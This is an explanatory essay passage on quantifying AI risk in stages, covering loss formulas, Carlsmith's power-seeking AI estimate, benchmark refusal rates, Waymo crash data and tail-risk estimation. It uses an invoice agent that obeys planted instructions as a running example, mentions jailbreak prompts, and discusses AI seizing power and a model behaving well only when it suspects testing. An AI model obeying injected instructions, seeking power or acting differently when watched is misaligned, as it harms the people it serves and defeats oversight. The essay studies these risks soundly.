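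They also assume that automation does not change P(F). This is reasonable if one team finishes and tests the model before another team decides how much freedom to give it. But suppose a clerk used to forward the agent only messages that looked like real invoices, and the company now lets it read the whole inbox. If the agent meets five times as many planted instructions, P(F) rises fivefold with no change to the model. If the company also removes some payment checks, so that P(H | F, A) rises from 0.105 to 0.5, losses will grow about 24-fold, whereas the formula, which holds P(F) fixed, predicts about fivefold growth.

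Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this premise can fail in either direction. Companies may test highly automated systems more carefully, or these systems may handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases. An analyst can avoid the problem for any single level of automation by measuring P(F) at that level, but the premise matters when someone uses the formula to predict the effect of changing the level.

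The third premise is that harm is certain once a bad output is executed. It lets Srivastava and Sah replace P(H | F, A) with the probability that a bad output is executed, which a company can measure from its own records. If the bank recovers two of the 5.25 wrong payments that go through, the premise overstates the harm, which is safer than understating it. Their related assumption that harm requires an executed output is a more serious problem, because some systems do harm by failing to act. The cruise control on the curved ramp contributes to a crash by not braking enough, and a log of executed commands might contain no bad command.

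### The Knight Capital calculation

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital released new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff stopped the system. Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to the incident. They estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million, rate its automation at 0.9, and write

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

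They conclude that P(F) was about 0.98 per software release, so that failure was nearly certain.

The calculation treats one actual loss as an expected loss, but an expected loss is an average over all releases, including those that went well. The incident alone shows that P(F) was greater than zero, not that it was high. To estimate P(F), one would need to know how many comparable releases Knight Capital made and how many went wrong. If 1 in 1,000 went wrong and the other two numbers were unchanged, the expected loss would be $450,000 per release, and a $440 million loss would still be possible.

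The calculation also uses 0.9, the firm's position on the automation scale, where the formula needs the probability of harm at that position. In the lending example, Srivastava and Sah pair an automation level of 0.9 with a probability of 0.85. Using 0.85 for Knight Capital would make P(F) equal to 1.04, which is impossible. Even as an automation level, 0.9 conflicts with their own definition, which takes the highest of three scores: decision authority, difficulty of override and slowness of detection. A system that decides alone scores 1 for decision authority, so Knight Capital's fully autonomous trading should score 1 overall.

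The $500 million figure has a similar defect. It is the maximum loss, but the formula requires the average loss when harm occurs. If the average were $200 million, the same calculation would give a P(F) of 2.4.

They estimate that better oversight would have reduced the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, which lowers the expected loss by 83% whatever P(F) is. But the 0.15 is an assumption, and the dollar value of the reduction depends on P(F). With P(F) at 0.98, oversight costing $1 million to $5 million a year looks clearly worthwhile. If 1 release in 1,000 fails, the same oversight saves $375,000 per release on average, so at $5 million a year it would pay for itself only if the firm made at least 14 such releases a year.

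Their proposed oversight includes a switch that stops trading within five minutes, which would mostly reduce the loss rather than prevent it. If the losses built up evenly over the 45 minutes, Knight Capital would have lost about $49 million in the first five. Automation therefore affects severity as well as the probability of harm, but the formula leaves A out of E[S | H]. Srivastava and Sah list this as an open question. They also say that the firm's high automation may have discouraged careful testing, which would violate their second premise.

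### R-BED conditions every factor on the system

Later in the same year, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, revised the formula. A now stands for the whole configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. The expected loss from unsafe responses is

E[Loss | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | A, F) × E[S | A, F, H]

This formula follows from the chain rule and the definition of a conditional average, so it doesn't require automation to leave P(F) or the severity unchanged. But it gives less guidance about changes. Under the earlier version, the invoice company could measure P(F) once and reuse it after removing its reviewers. Under this one, removing them changes A, so the company needs a reason to believe that the old numbers still apply. R-BED includes rules for deciding when evidence has expired.

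Srivastava also adds two kinds of loss missing from the first formula. For harm from intended behaviour, written N, the expected loss is P(N | A) × E[S | N, A]. This term can include the $490 bills, which add about one cent per message. For misuse, he multiplies the probability that someone attempts it, the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, and the average loss when it succeeds. He warns that the number of attempts can change in response to the system and its controls.

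The expected losses from these pathways can be added even if the pathways are related, as long as no loss is counted twice. Losses from planted instructions are easy to count twice, because the fraudster misuses the agent and the agent also responds unsafely. Entering the $21,000 under both headings would give $42,000. When analysts don't know how much two pathways overlap, Srivastava recommends using the sum as an upper bound. The true figure lies between the larger of the two losses and their sum.

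R-BED also distinguishes identities, which are always true, from models, which need assumptions. For example, the share of unsafe responses that are contained equals the probability that a monitor detects an unsafe response, times the probability that someone then intervenes in time, times the probability that the intervention contains it. This is an identity. The claim that containing 60% of unsafe responses prevents 60% of the damage is a model, because it assumes that the monitor is equally good at catching harmful and harmless cases. If 20 out of 100 unsafe responses would cause damage, containing 60 at random leaves 8 harmful ones on average, but all 20 remain if the 60 contained would have been harmless anyway.

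Both works are preprints, and nobody has validated either formula empirically. R-BED's main example, an agent that issues refunds, uses only invented data. Srivastava sets out seven hypotheses about whether the method helps in practice, but nobody has tested them. Srivastava and Sah estimate that testing whether automation increases harm would require more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, as well as data on how many systems had no incident.

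### Pathways scored in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reactor analysts' method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because nobody can divide a network into parts with known failure rates. The network's behaviour can also change after an update, and it may meet its objective in ways its designers didn't expect.

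Their method starts from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace pathways forwards from these aspects to harm in society, and backwards from harms to the aspects that would make them possible. They record their assumptions and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

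Assessors consider how aspects interact while they trace a pathway, so they can allow for dependence without a formula. This makes the method usable when there is little data, but the treatment of dependence is then hard to check. Two teams might agree on every aspect and still disagree about how strongly the aspects reinforce one another.

Multiplying bands also makes them wider. If each of three stages has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Such a range could still show that one risk is much larger than another, but the invoice company could not use it to decide how much money to set aside.

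### Markov chains and copulas

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a business process in which AI replaces some of the steps. The example is a delivery company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them to customers. Perrier gives each step a probability distribution for its cost or delay, changes the distribution for steps where the company adopts AI, and simulates the whole process many times.

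The steps need to be connected mathematically, and one option is a Markov chain, in which the process moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. As in the earthquake formula, the next state depends only on the current one. The chain can represent the possibility that AI makes minor failures less likely but direct jumps to major failure more likely. It will be wrong, however, if the current state leaves out something important. For example, a warehouse that has just recovered from its third failure of the day may have exhausted staff, even though its state in the model is "normal".

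The other option is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. An analyst can estimate how often each step has a severe delay, then choose a copula to describe how often severe delays coincide. Suppose picking and delivery each have a severe delay on 5% of days. Both are severely delayed on 0.25% of days if the delays are independent, but on 5% of days, 20 times as often, if they always coincide. Separate records of the two steps fit either case, so the analyst needs records of both steps on the same days to choose between them.

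This choice affects the chance of an extremely bad day. It doesn't affect the average total delay, because averages add regardless of dependence. In the invoice chain, the stages are multiplied instead of added, so the average loss increases if the payments that fraudsters request are also the ones that the checks tend to miss.

AI failures are often too new for analysts to have much data, so Perrier borrows "lookalike" distributions from similar systems. For a warehouse robot with AI, he would start with data on ordinary warehouse robots and add a small probability of extreme failure, set by expert judgement. Data from the new robot would gradually replace this initial estimate. But a lookalike for one step gives analysts little information about how that step's failures coincide with those of other steps. If the company uses the same AI model for forecasting and picking, one error could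 disrupt both, and data from separate, older machines would not show this.

### Misuse models from SaferAI

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has helped develop models of how much AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks and other misuse, using an approach described by Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff. Analysts choose a scenario and estimate how often someone attempts the attack, how likely the attacker is to complete each step, and how much damage a successful attack causes. They first use historical data to estimate these numbers for attackers without AI. Experts then judge how much a language model would change each number, given the model's scores on tests of hacking ability. A simulation draws values from the experts' ranges and produces a range for annual damage.

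AI can increase the total damage from attacks by raising the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of completing each step of an attack, or the damage per successful attack. Splitting the estimate this way shows which steps are bottlenecks, where a defence would help most.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, and experts think it equally likely that a new AI model is strong or weak at hacking. An attacker completes each step 90% of the time with a strong model and 10% of the time with a weak one. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6% chance of success. But this is wrong because the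 model is either strong at all four steps or weak at all four. The chance of completing the whole attack is 66% with a strong model and almost zero with a weak one, so the correct average is 33%, about five times the estimate that treats the steps as independent.

In earlier work, Jackson and colleagues proposed a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. "Hacking ability" could point to all four steps, which would solve the problem in the example. But each added yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities a variable needs. A variable with ten such causes needs 1,024, one for each combination, and experts have little data for most combinations. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so analysts need extensions to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

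### Catastrophe as a product

Some researchers use the same arithmetic for events that have never happened. The best-known example is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered whether, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. He divided the scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

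| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems with safe aims are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
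| This continues until humans have permanently lost nearly all power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

*Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, notes that Carlsmith later raised his estimate from about 5% to over 10%. An increase of that size doesn't require a large change to any single premise, since raising both of the 40% figures to 57% would double the estimate.

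*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three defences against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global one. The risk of extinction is the probability that prevention fails, times the probability that response fails given that prevention has failed, times the probability that resilience fails given that both have failed. Halving any factor halves the risk if the other two stay the same. The article also discusses underlying conditions that weaken several defences together. A war, for example, could make an engineered pandemic more likely and also disrupt the medical response.

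A successful defence can change the later factors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that preventing the more recoverable catastrophes raises the share of the remaining ones that are unrecoverable. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and humanity would fail to recover in a fifth of cases, so the existential risk is 2%. A new safeguard reduces the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 8% to 2%, but the chance of an unrecoverable one only from 2% to 1.5%. The total chance of a catastrophe is now 3.5%. An analyst who still assumes that a fifth are unrecoverable will calculate an existential risk of 0.7% instead of the correct 1.5%.

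Sienicki and Sienicki also add a separate term for permanent harm without a sudden catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control over important institutions. This term has the same role in their calculation as the term for intended behaviour has in R-BED's calculation of a company's losses. Carlsmith's product has no such term because it covers only one type of scenario, not all existential risk from AI.

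### The multiple-stage fallacy

*Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver to explain an objection by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

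Yudkowsky thinks this kind of forecast tends to go wrong in three ways. First, forecasters may fail to make the later probabilities properly conditional. A candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than they first thought, but it is hard to adjust enough for wins they have only imagined. Second, they may treat optional stages as necessary, as Silver did with a contested convention that never took place. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages pushes the answer towards zero. Six stages at 60% each give a total probability of 5%, compared with 53% if each is given 90%.

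In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. He criticises Jeff Kaufman, who had used it to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps having gone well, and in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he accepts that people can misuse the method. The chain rule is valid for any number of stages, so his reply answers the charge that he multiplied the wrong kind of probability, but it doesn't show that his conditional probabilities were accurate.

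The same dispute arose over Carlsmith's report. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, also multiplied probabilities, but he used three factors (85%, 95% and 95%) and put the risk at 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that 77% is probably too low, partly because he may not have fully avoided the fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways that don't meet all three conditions. But he attributes most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and his own 77% to real disagreement about AI. Carlsmith takes the worry about stages seriously and included a version of his argument with fewer premises. He also argues that not splitting a claim into stages can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold.

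*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith lists the steps to disaster rather than the steps needed to reach a safe state. This choice can greatly affect the estimate. If safety requires five achievements, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of safety is 33% and the risk is 67%. Accepting both these probabilities and those in Carlsmith's table is a contradiction if the two lists cover the same outcomes, so calculating the risk both ways is a useful check.

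The opposite mistake is to list many alternative routes to an outcome. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how this can make almost anything look likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give the outcome a 65% chance. If all ten depend on the same unlikely breakthrough, the chance may be close to 10%.

These errors mainly affect probabilities that come from judgement. If the invoice company counts how many of the agent's actual wrong payments get through its checks, the result is already conditional on the earlier stages, because the company is counting only payments the agent got wrong. Carlsmith relied on judgement because he had no such cases to count.

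## Measuring each stage in a deployed system

A company that already runs an AI system can collect data on every stage, but each needs a different kind of evidence. For R-BED's loss formula, Srivastava asks for failure data from a stated mix of operating conditions, safeguard tests that start from a failure, and separate data on consequences. The stage model splits the failure data into hazard and response.

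### Evidence for the hazard, the response and the damage

The hazard rate has to come from operating data. The invoice company could draw 10,000 messages at random and pay people to look for planted instructions. If they find 10, the estimate is 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If the company repeated this many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. An automatic filter would find more cases for the same effort, but people would still have to read a random sample of the messages it didn't flag to estimate how many attacks it missed.

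To measure the response, testers can feed the planted instructions found in the sample to the deployed version of the agent in a copy of the payment system, and count how often the agent makes a wrong payment.

Engineers have to measure the response in units that match the harm. If a driverless car's software misses a pedestrian in one camera frame, it gets another chance a fraction of a second later, but if it keeps missing them for two seconds, the car may hit them. Engineers need to estimate the probability of a two-second miss from whole encounters. They can't calculate it by multiplying single-frame error rates, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next.

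Testers measure the safeguards by deliberately putting unsafe responses into the process and counting how many get through. The invoice company's testers could save the wrong payments that the agent makes when it obeys planted instructions, and put those into the real review queue rather than invented errors. A block at the bank would stop any money from leaving. Estimating the size of the loss requires separate data, such as past thefts, the bank's record of recovered payments and insurance claims.

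Human reviewers need the same kind of test. Srivastava credits them only after someone has seeded errors into their work at a realistic workload and measured how many they catch, how quickly they escalate problems and how often they block something correct. A reviewer who can't block or reverse a payment gets no credit, however many errors they notice.

### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

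Most published safety tests cover only the response. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases for comparing AI models. It found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases a model passes or fails, and 89% used a fixed set of test data. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A benchmark's pass or fail rate is a real frequency, but it applies only to the mix of hazards its designers chose.

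Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of test photos affects measured accuracy, using the example of a program that recognises 95% of cat photos and 85% of dog photos. A tester who uses 900 cat photos and 100 dog photos measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cat photos and 900 dog photos measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the program would get 90.7% of photos right. Either tester could have calculated that figure by scoring cats and dogs separately and weighting the scores by the real proportions.

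Weighting works only if the cases within each group are also typical. A program that struggles with black cats at night will do worse in winter, when nights are longer, even if the ratio of cats to dogs stays the same. Wiesbrock's method, whose main example is automatic trains, therefore describes the operating conditions in more detail. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another. Software then draws test cases in those proportions. The test results are only as accurate as these frequencies, so the engineers still need operating data.

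Yu and colleagues apply a similar correction to language models. For each type of harmful request, they multiply the share that a model failed to refuse by how often that type occurs in WildChat, a collection of about a million real messages to chatbots. In the benchmark they use, a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o refused about half of the requests in each of two categories, sexual content and violence or extremism. But sexual content made up 5.9% of the real messages, and violence or extremism 0.8%. The products are therefore 3.0% and 0.4%, about a sevenfold difference despite nearly identical refusal rates.

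The correction can introduce its own error, because the refusal rate comes from requests written for a test, while the prevalence comes from ordinary users, whose messages in the same category may be much milder. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample and offer the results as rough magnitudes.

Another example is an estimate of the cost of copyright violations. A model reproduced protected text in 0.6% of tests that used known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. About 1% of WildChat messages contained a jailbreak. The United States has roughly 2 federal copyright lawsuits for every 1,000 takedown notices. Combined with assumptions about the number of users, their requests and the cost of a case, these figures give around $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. The lawsuit figure is the weakest part of the estimate,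 because it covers disputes over online material in general and may be a poor guide to how often copyright owners sue over a chatbot's answer.

### The three stages in automated driving

Driverless cars provide unusually good data on all three stages. The hazard is a traffic conflict, which is a situation, such as a van pulling out of a side street, that will end in a collision unless somebody acts. The response is what the car does about it, and the damage is any injury that follows.

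Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in the United States, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Suppose one of these cars encounters 500 conflicts per million miles and 1.25% of them end in a collision, giving 6.25 collisions per million miles. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* reports that about 10.7% of Waymo's collisions between June 2025 and May 2026 injured someone. Multiplying 6.25 by 0.107 gives about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the rate Waymo publishes.

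The match is not evidence for the first two numbers, because they were invented to produce it. A car that met 1,000 conflicts and hit something in 0.625% of them would have the same crash rate. To learn whether a car is good at avoiding conflicts or at avoiding a crash once it is in one, engineers have to measure conflicts separately.

To measure collision avoidance, engineers can rebuild past crashes in a simulator and replace one of the drivers with the car's software, as Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo did in 2021. This tests the response to conflicts that are known to be dangerous. But the sample contains only conflicts that human drivers failed to escape, so it leaves out the ones that people usually handle well and any that only a driverless car would cause, for instance by stopping where no human would.

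A simulator can also generate ordinary traffic and let conflicts arise by themselves. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the route-planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, this way in about 6,000 simulated trips. The software crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator told the software exactly where every other vehicle was, so this rate excludes crashes caused by sensor errors. The rate would apply to real roads only if the simulated drivers caused conflicts as often as real ones do.

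For injuries, the equivalent of an earthquake engineer's fragility curve plots the probability of injury against the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. Waymo estimates this change from its cars' sensor data, and it was below 1 mph in 41% of reported collisions. In a hypothetical set of 100 collisions, 41 are of this kind and injure nobody, 50 are moderate with a 10% chance of injury, and 9 are severe with a 60% chance. The expected number of injury crashes is then 5 + 5.4, or about 10. Engineers can therefore use minor collisions to estimate injuries without waiting for serious ones. But this method doesn't cover every road user, and Waymo excludes crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from its speed-change figures.

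### Waymo's crash comparison

Counting injury crashes per mile gives a single estimate of risk across the hazard, response and damage stages. Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, on surface streets in five areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
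| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes. Applying the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its confidence intervals gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. The rate of serious crashes is less certain because it is based on only about three. Its interval runs from 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, so the upper bound is more than ten times the lower. Even the upper bound is far below the human rate of 0.21.

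These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not errors in the human rate. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% aren't reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for its cars spending more time in some parts of a city than in others. It doesn't adjust for unreported airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

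Other measures of damage give similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that the institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety aids.

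A crash rate can depend more on how a crash is defined than on how the cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles for driverless cars, but its incidents include near misses and come from several places, while its miles come only from California. The paper therefore warns against comparing the figure with human crash rates.

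Exposure can be uncertain as well. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the incident rate across the US industry fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents almost doubled, and the rate fell only because the cars drove about 3.3 times as far. No one published the total mileage for 2025, so the estimate scales up Waymo's miles using the average of two figures for its market share, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a rate between about 4.3 and 7.4, which is still a fall, but perhaps by only a fifth.

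### How driving style changes the conflicts a car meets

A driver who leaves a long gap to the car ahead and slows down before junctions has fewer emergencies. A car's hazard rate therefore depends partly on how it is driven, whereas a building has no effect on how often earthquakes occur.

This can make a safer car look worse at the response stage. Suppose that 450 of the 500 conflicts per million miles are easy, with a 0.5% chance of a collision, and 50 are hard, with an 8% chance. The car has 2.25 collisions in the easy conflicts and 4 in the hard ones, or 6.25 in total. Its engineers then make it more cautious, so that it meets only 150 easy conflicts but still 50 hard ones. It handles each kind of conflict as well as before, so it now has 4.75 collisions per million miles. But the share of conflicts that end in a collision rises from 1.25% to about 2.4%, because a larger share of them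 are hard.

Engineers who measured the response on the old set of conflicts would therefore have to measure it again on the new set, or keep separate figures for easy and hard conflicts. If they combined the new hazard rate with the old response rate, they would predict 2.5 collisions per million miles, roughly half the true number.

Waymo's crashes differ in kind from those of human drivers. It has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the expected human total and nearly half of Waymo's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash that falls by more than the average becomes a smaller share of the total. A cautious car can avoid many conflicts at an intersection, but it has less influence over a driver who follows it too closely. This may explain part of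 the difference, although crash counts alone can't show whether a car avoided a conflict entirely or got into one and escaped without a crash.

The injury stage also depends on this mix. The average number of injuries per collision among human drivers gives too much weight to collisions at intersections, so an engineer could not safely multiply it by Waymo's collision rate.

Some damage follows a response that may have been safe. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so an end-to-end rate like this includes such cases, while a chain that starts from the car's unsafe responses would leave them out.

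### What a run of clean tests can prove

A system can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 10% of the time has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 tests in a row. So if a system passes all 29, either its failure rate is below 10% or the testers have seen a result that happens less than one time in 20. Statisticians express this as a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence.

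Showing a lower failure rate takes far more tests. Srivastava gives 299 tests without a failure for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. When no test fails, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A tester who sees one failure needs 473 tests instead of 299 to show a rate below 1%.

Splitting the risk into stages can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If the invoice agent resists 299 planted instructions in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the agent obeys fewer than 1 in 100. Since 1 message in 1,000 carries a planted instruction, this means fewer than 1 wrong payment of this kind per 100,000 messages. To reach the same conclusion with the same confidence using ordinary messages, the company would have to check almost 300,000 of them. The smaller test is enough only if its planted instructions resemble the ones in the inbox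 and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is right.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose 300 tests consist of 30 attacks, each worded in 10 slightly different ways, and the agent always reacts the same way to all 10 wordings. The 300 tests then count as only 30, and the bound is close to 10% instead of 1%. The tester also needs to fix the number of tests in advance. Someone who keeps changing the prompts and starting again after each failure will eventually get 299 tests in a row without a failure.

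By the same rule, it would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a car's rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Fatal crashes are much rarer. If human drivers had one per 100 million miles, it would take 300 million miles without one to show that a car does better, more than Waymo has driven in total. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

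### Testing a safeguard by switching it off

A company can measure a safeguard's effect by comparing the damage with and without it. In Srivastava's invented example, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with the safeguard off, and 1 of 80 with it on. The rates are 30% and 1.25%, so the safeguard appears to prevent about 96% of the harm.

Those counts are small, so he compares a pessimistic estimate for each group. The 95% interval for 12 out of 40 goes down to about 16.6%, and the interval for 1 out of 80 goes up to about 6.8%. Dividing 6.8 by 16.6 gives 0.41. On this evidence, the company can claim that the safeguard prevents at least 59% of the harm, but not that it prevents 96%. If the invoice company had a safeguard with these results, its expected loss would be nearly ten times as high under the 59% figure as under the 96% figure.

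The two groups must differ only in whether the safeguard is present. If testers use clumsy forgeries in the group with the safeguard and skilful ones in the group without it, the safeguard will seem more effective than it is, because clumsy forgeries are easier to catch. Randomly dividing one collection of wrong payments between the groups avoids this. The group without the safeguard should run in a copy of the system, where an uncaught payment loses no money.

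This kind of test measures a safeguard alongside whatever else was running. Suppose the company tests its monitoring program while its human reviewers are at work, and finds that switching the program off makes little difference. The program might be useless, or the reviewers might be catching the same payments. The company needs to know which before it dismisses the reviewers on the grounds that the program also checks payments.

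Testing two safeguards separately also doesn't measure how often both miss the same wrong payment. Suppose one misses 10% of wrong payments and the other misses 20%. If they fail independently, 2% of wrong payments will get past both. Without that assumption, Srivastava gives only a range of 0% to 10%. Running the safeguards together on the same seeded payments would measure how many both miss.

### Responses too rare to appear in tests

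Some unsafe responses are too rare to appear in any test of practical size, but a system with millions of users may produce them. Several methods use other information to try to estimate how often these responses occur.

Importance sampling concentrates tests on inputs that are likely to cause failures, then adjusts the result for how often those inputs occur. Suppose that 1 planted instruction in 100,000 imitates the company's finance director, and that the agent obeys 20% of these. A random sample of 10,000 planted instructions would probably contain no such imitations. A tester can instead write 100 of them, measure the 20% rate, and multiply it by 1 in 100,000. This gives a 1 in 500,000 chance that a planted instruction imitates the director and is obeyed. The method depends on knowing which inputs are dangerous and how common they are.

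Extreme-value statistics uses the largest values in a small sample to predict the largest value in a bigger one. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of river levels. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed making similar forecasts for language models. A language model picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so even a prompt that it answers safely has some probability of producing an unsafe answer. Suppose the highest value of this probability is 1 in 10 million among 1,000 prompts, and 1 in a million among 10,000. If the highest value keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will reach 1 in 100 among 100 million prompts.

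Such a forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the tested ones and that the pattern continues. A rare phrase that makes the model behave in a completely different way might not appear in the first 10,000 prompts. An attacker who searches for bad prompts will reach the extreme values sooner than ordinary users.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety theory, wants to estimate these probabilities without finding a single bad input. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts with a distribution of possible inputs and a second program, a catastrophe detector, that recognises disastrous outputs. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The researchers follow the whole distribution through these layers instead of individual inputs. In the simplest version, they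 describe the numbers at each layer by their averages and how they vary together, calculate the same description for the next layer, and repeat this until they reach the detector, where the last description gives a probability of catastrophe.

In principle, this could expose a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because the model might still have a small, calculable chance of making a mistake. But when the researchers published the method, it had not outperformed importance sampling in their experiments, and they did not know how to build a detector with the properties they needed.

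Dependence between events can also make an estimate wrong. In their example, an output counts as catastrophic only if 20 features of the model are active at once. If each is active 1 time in 100, independently of the others, the probability is 1 in 10⁴⁰. If one underlying cause activates all 20, the probability is 1 in 100. The Rasmussen team had the same difficulty with control rods, but an estimate for a neural network could be wrong by a much larger factor.

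### When evidence expires

Each measurement describes only the system as it was when tested. If the invoice company switches to a new model, the old tests no longer support the 5% figure for obeying planted instructions, though those instructions may still arrive at the same rate. If it lets the agent change suppliers' bank details as well as make payments, the old tests don't cover the new kind of unsafe response. If it replaces its reviewers, it has to repeat the seeded-payment test but not the tests of the model.

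Srivastava turns this into a set of rules. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards in use at the time, along with a date for review. The company also records how strongly the evidence depends on each component. His default table then determines what a change requires:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
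|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Discard |
| To some extent | No action | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No action | No action | Review |

If nobody has recorded what the evidence depends on, all but very small changes require a retest. The table lets a company keep most of its evidence after an update, but it relies on people to judge the dependencies correctly. Srivastava describes the settings as illustrative, and nobody has tested whether they catch the changes that matter.

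Evidence can also go out of date when people start using a system in new places. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, the Arizona Daily Star reports. Even a long record on surface streets couldn't have measured that problem.

A change for the worse can be hard to see in a long record. About 50 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles date from the last three months of the period. If a software update at the start of those months had doubled the injury rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the average for the whole record would have risen only to about 0.79, just above the range that chance could explain. Separate figures for each software version would show the change much sooner, but each figure would be based on fewer miles and therefore have a wider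 interval.

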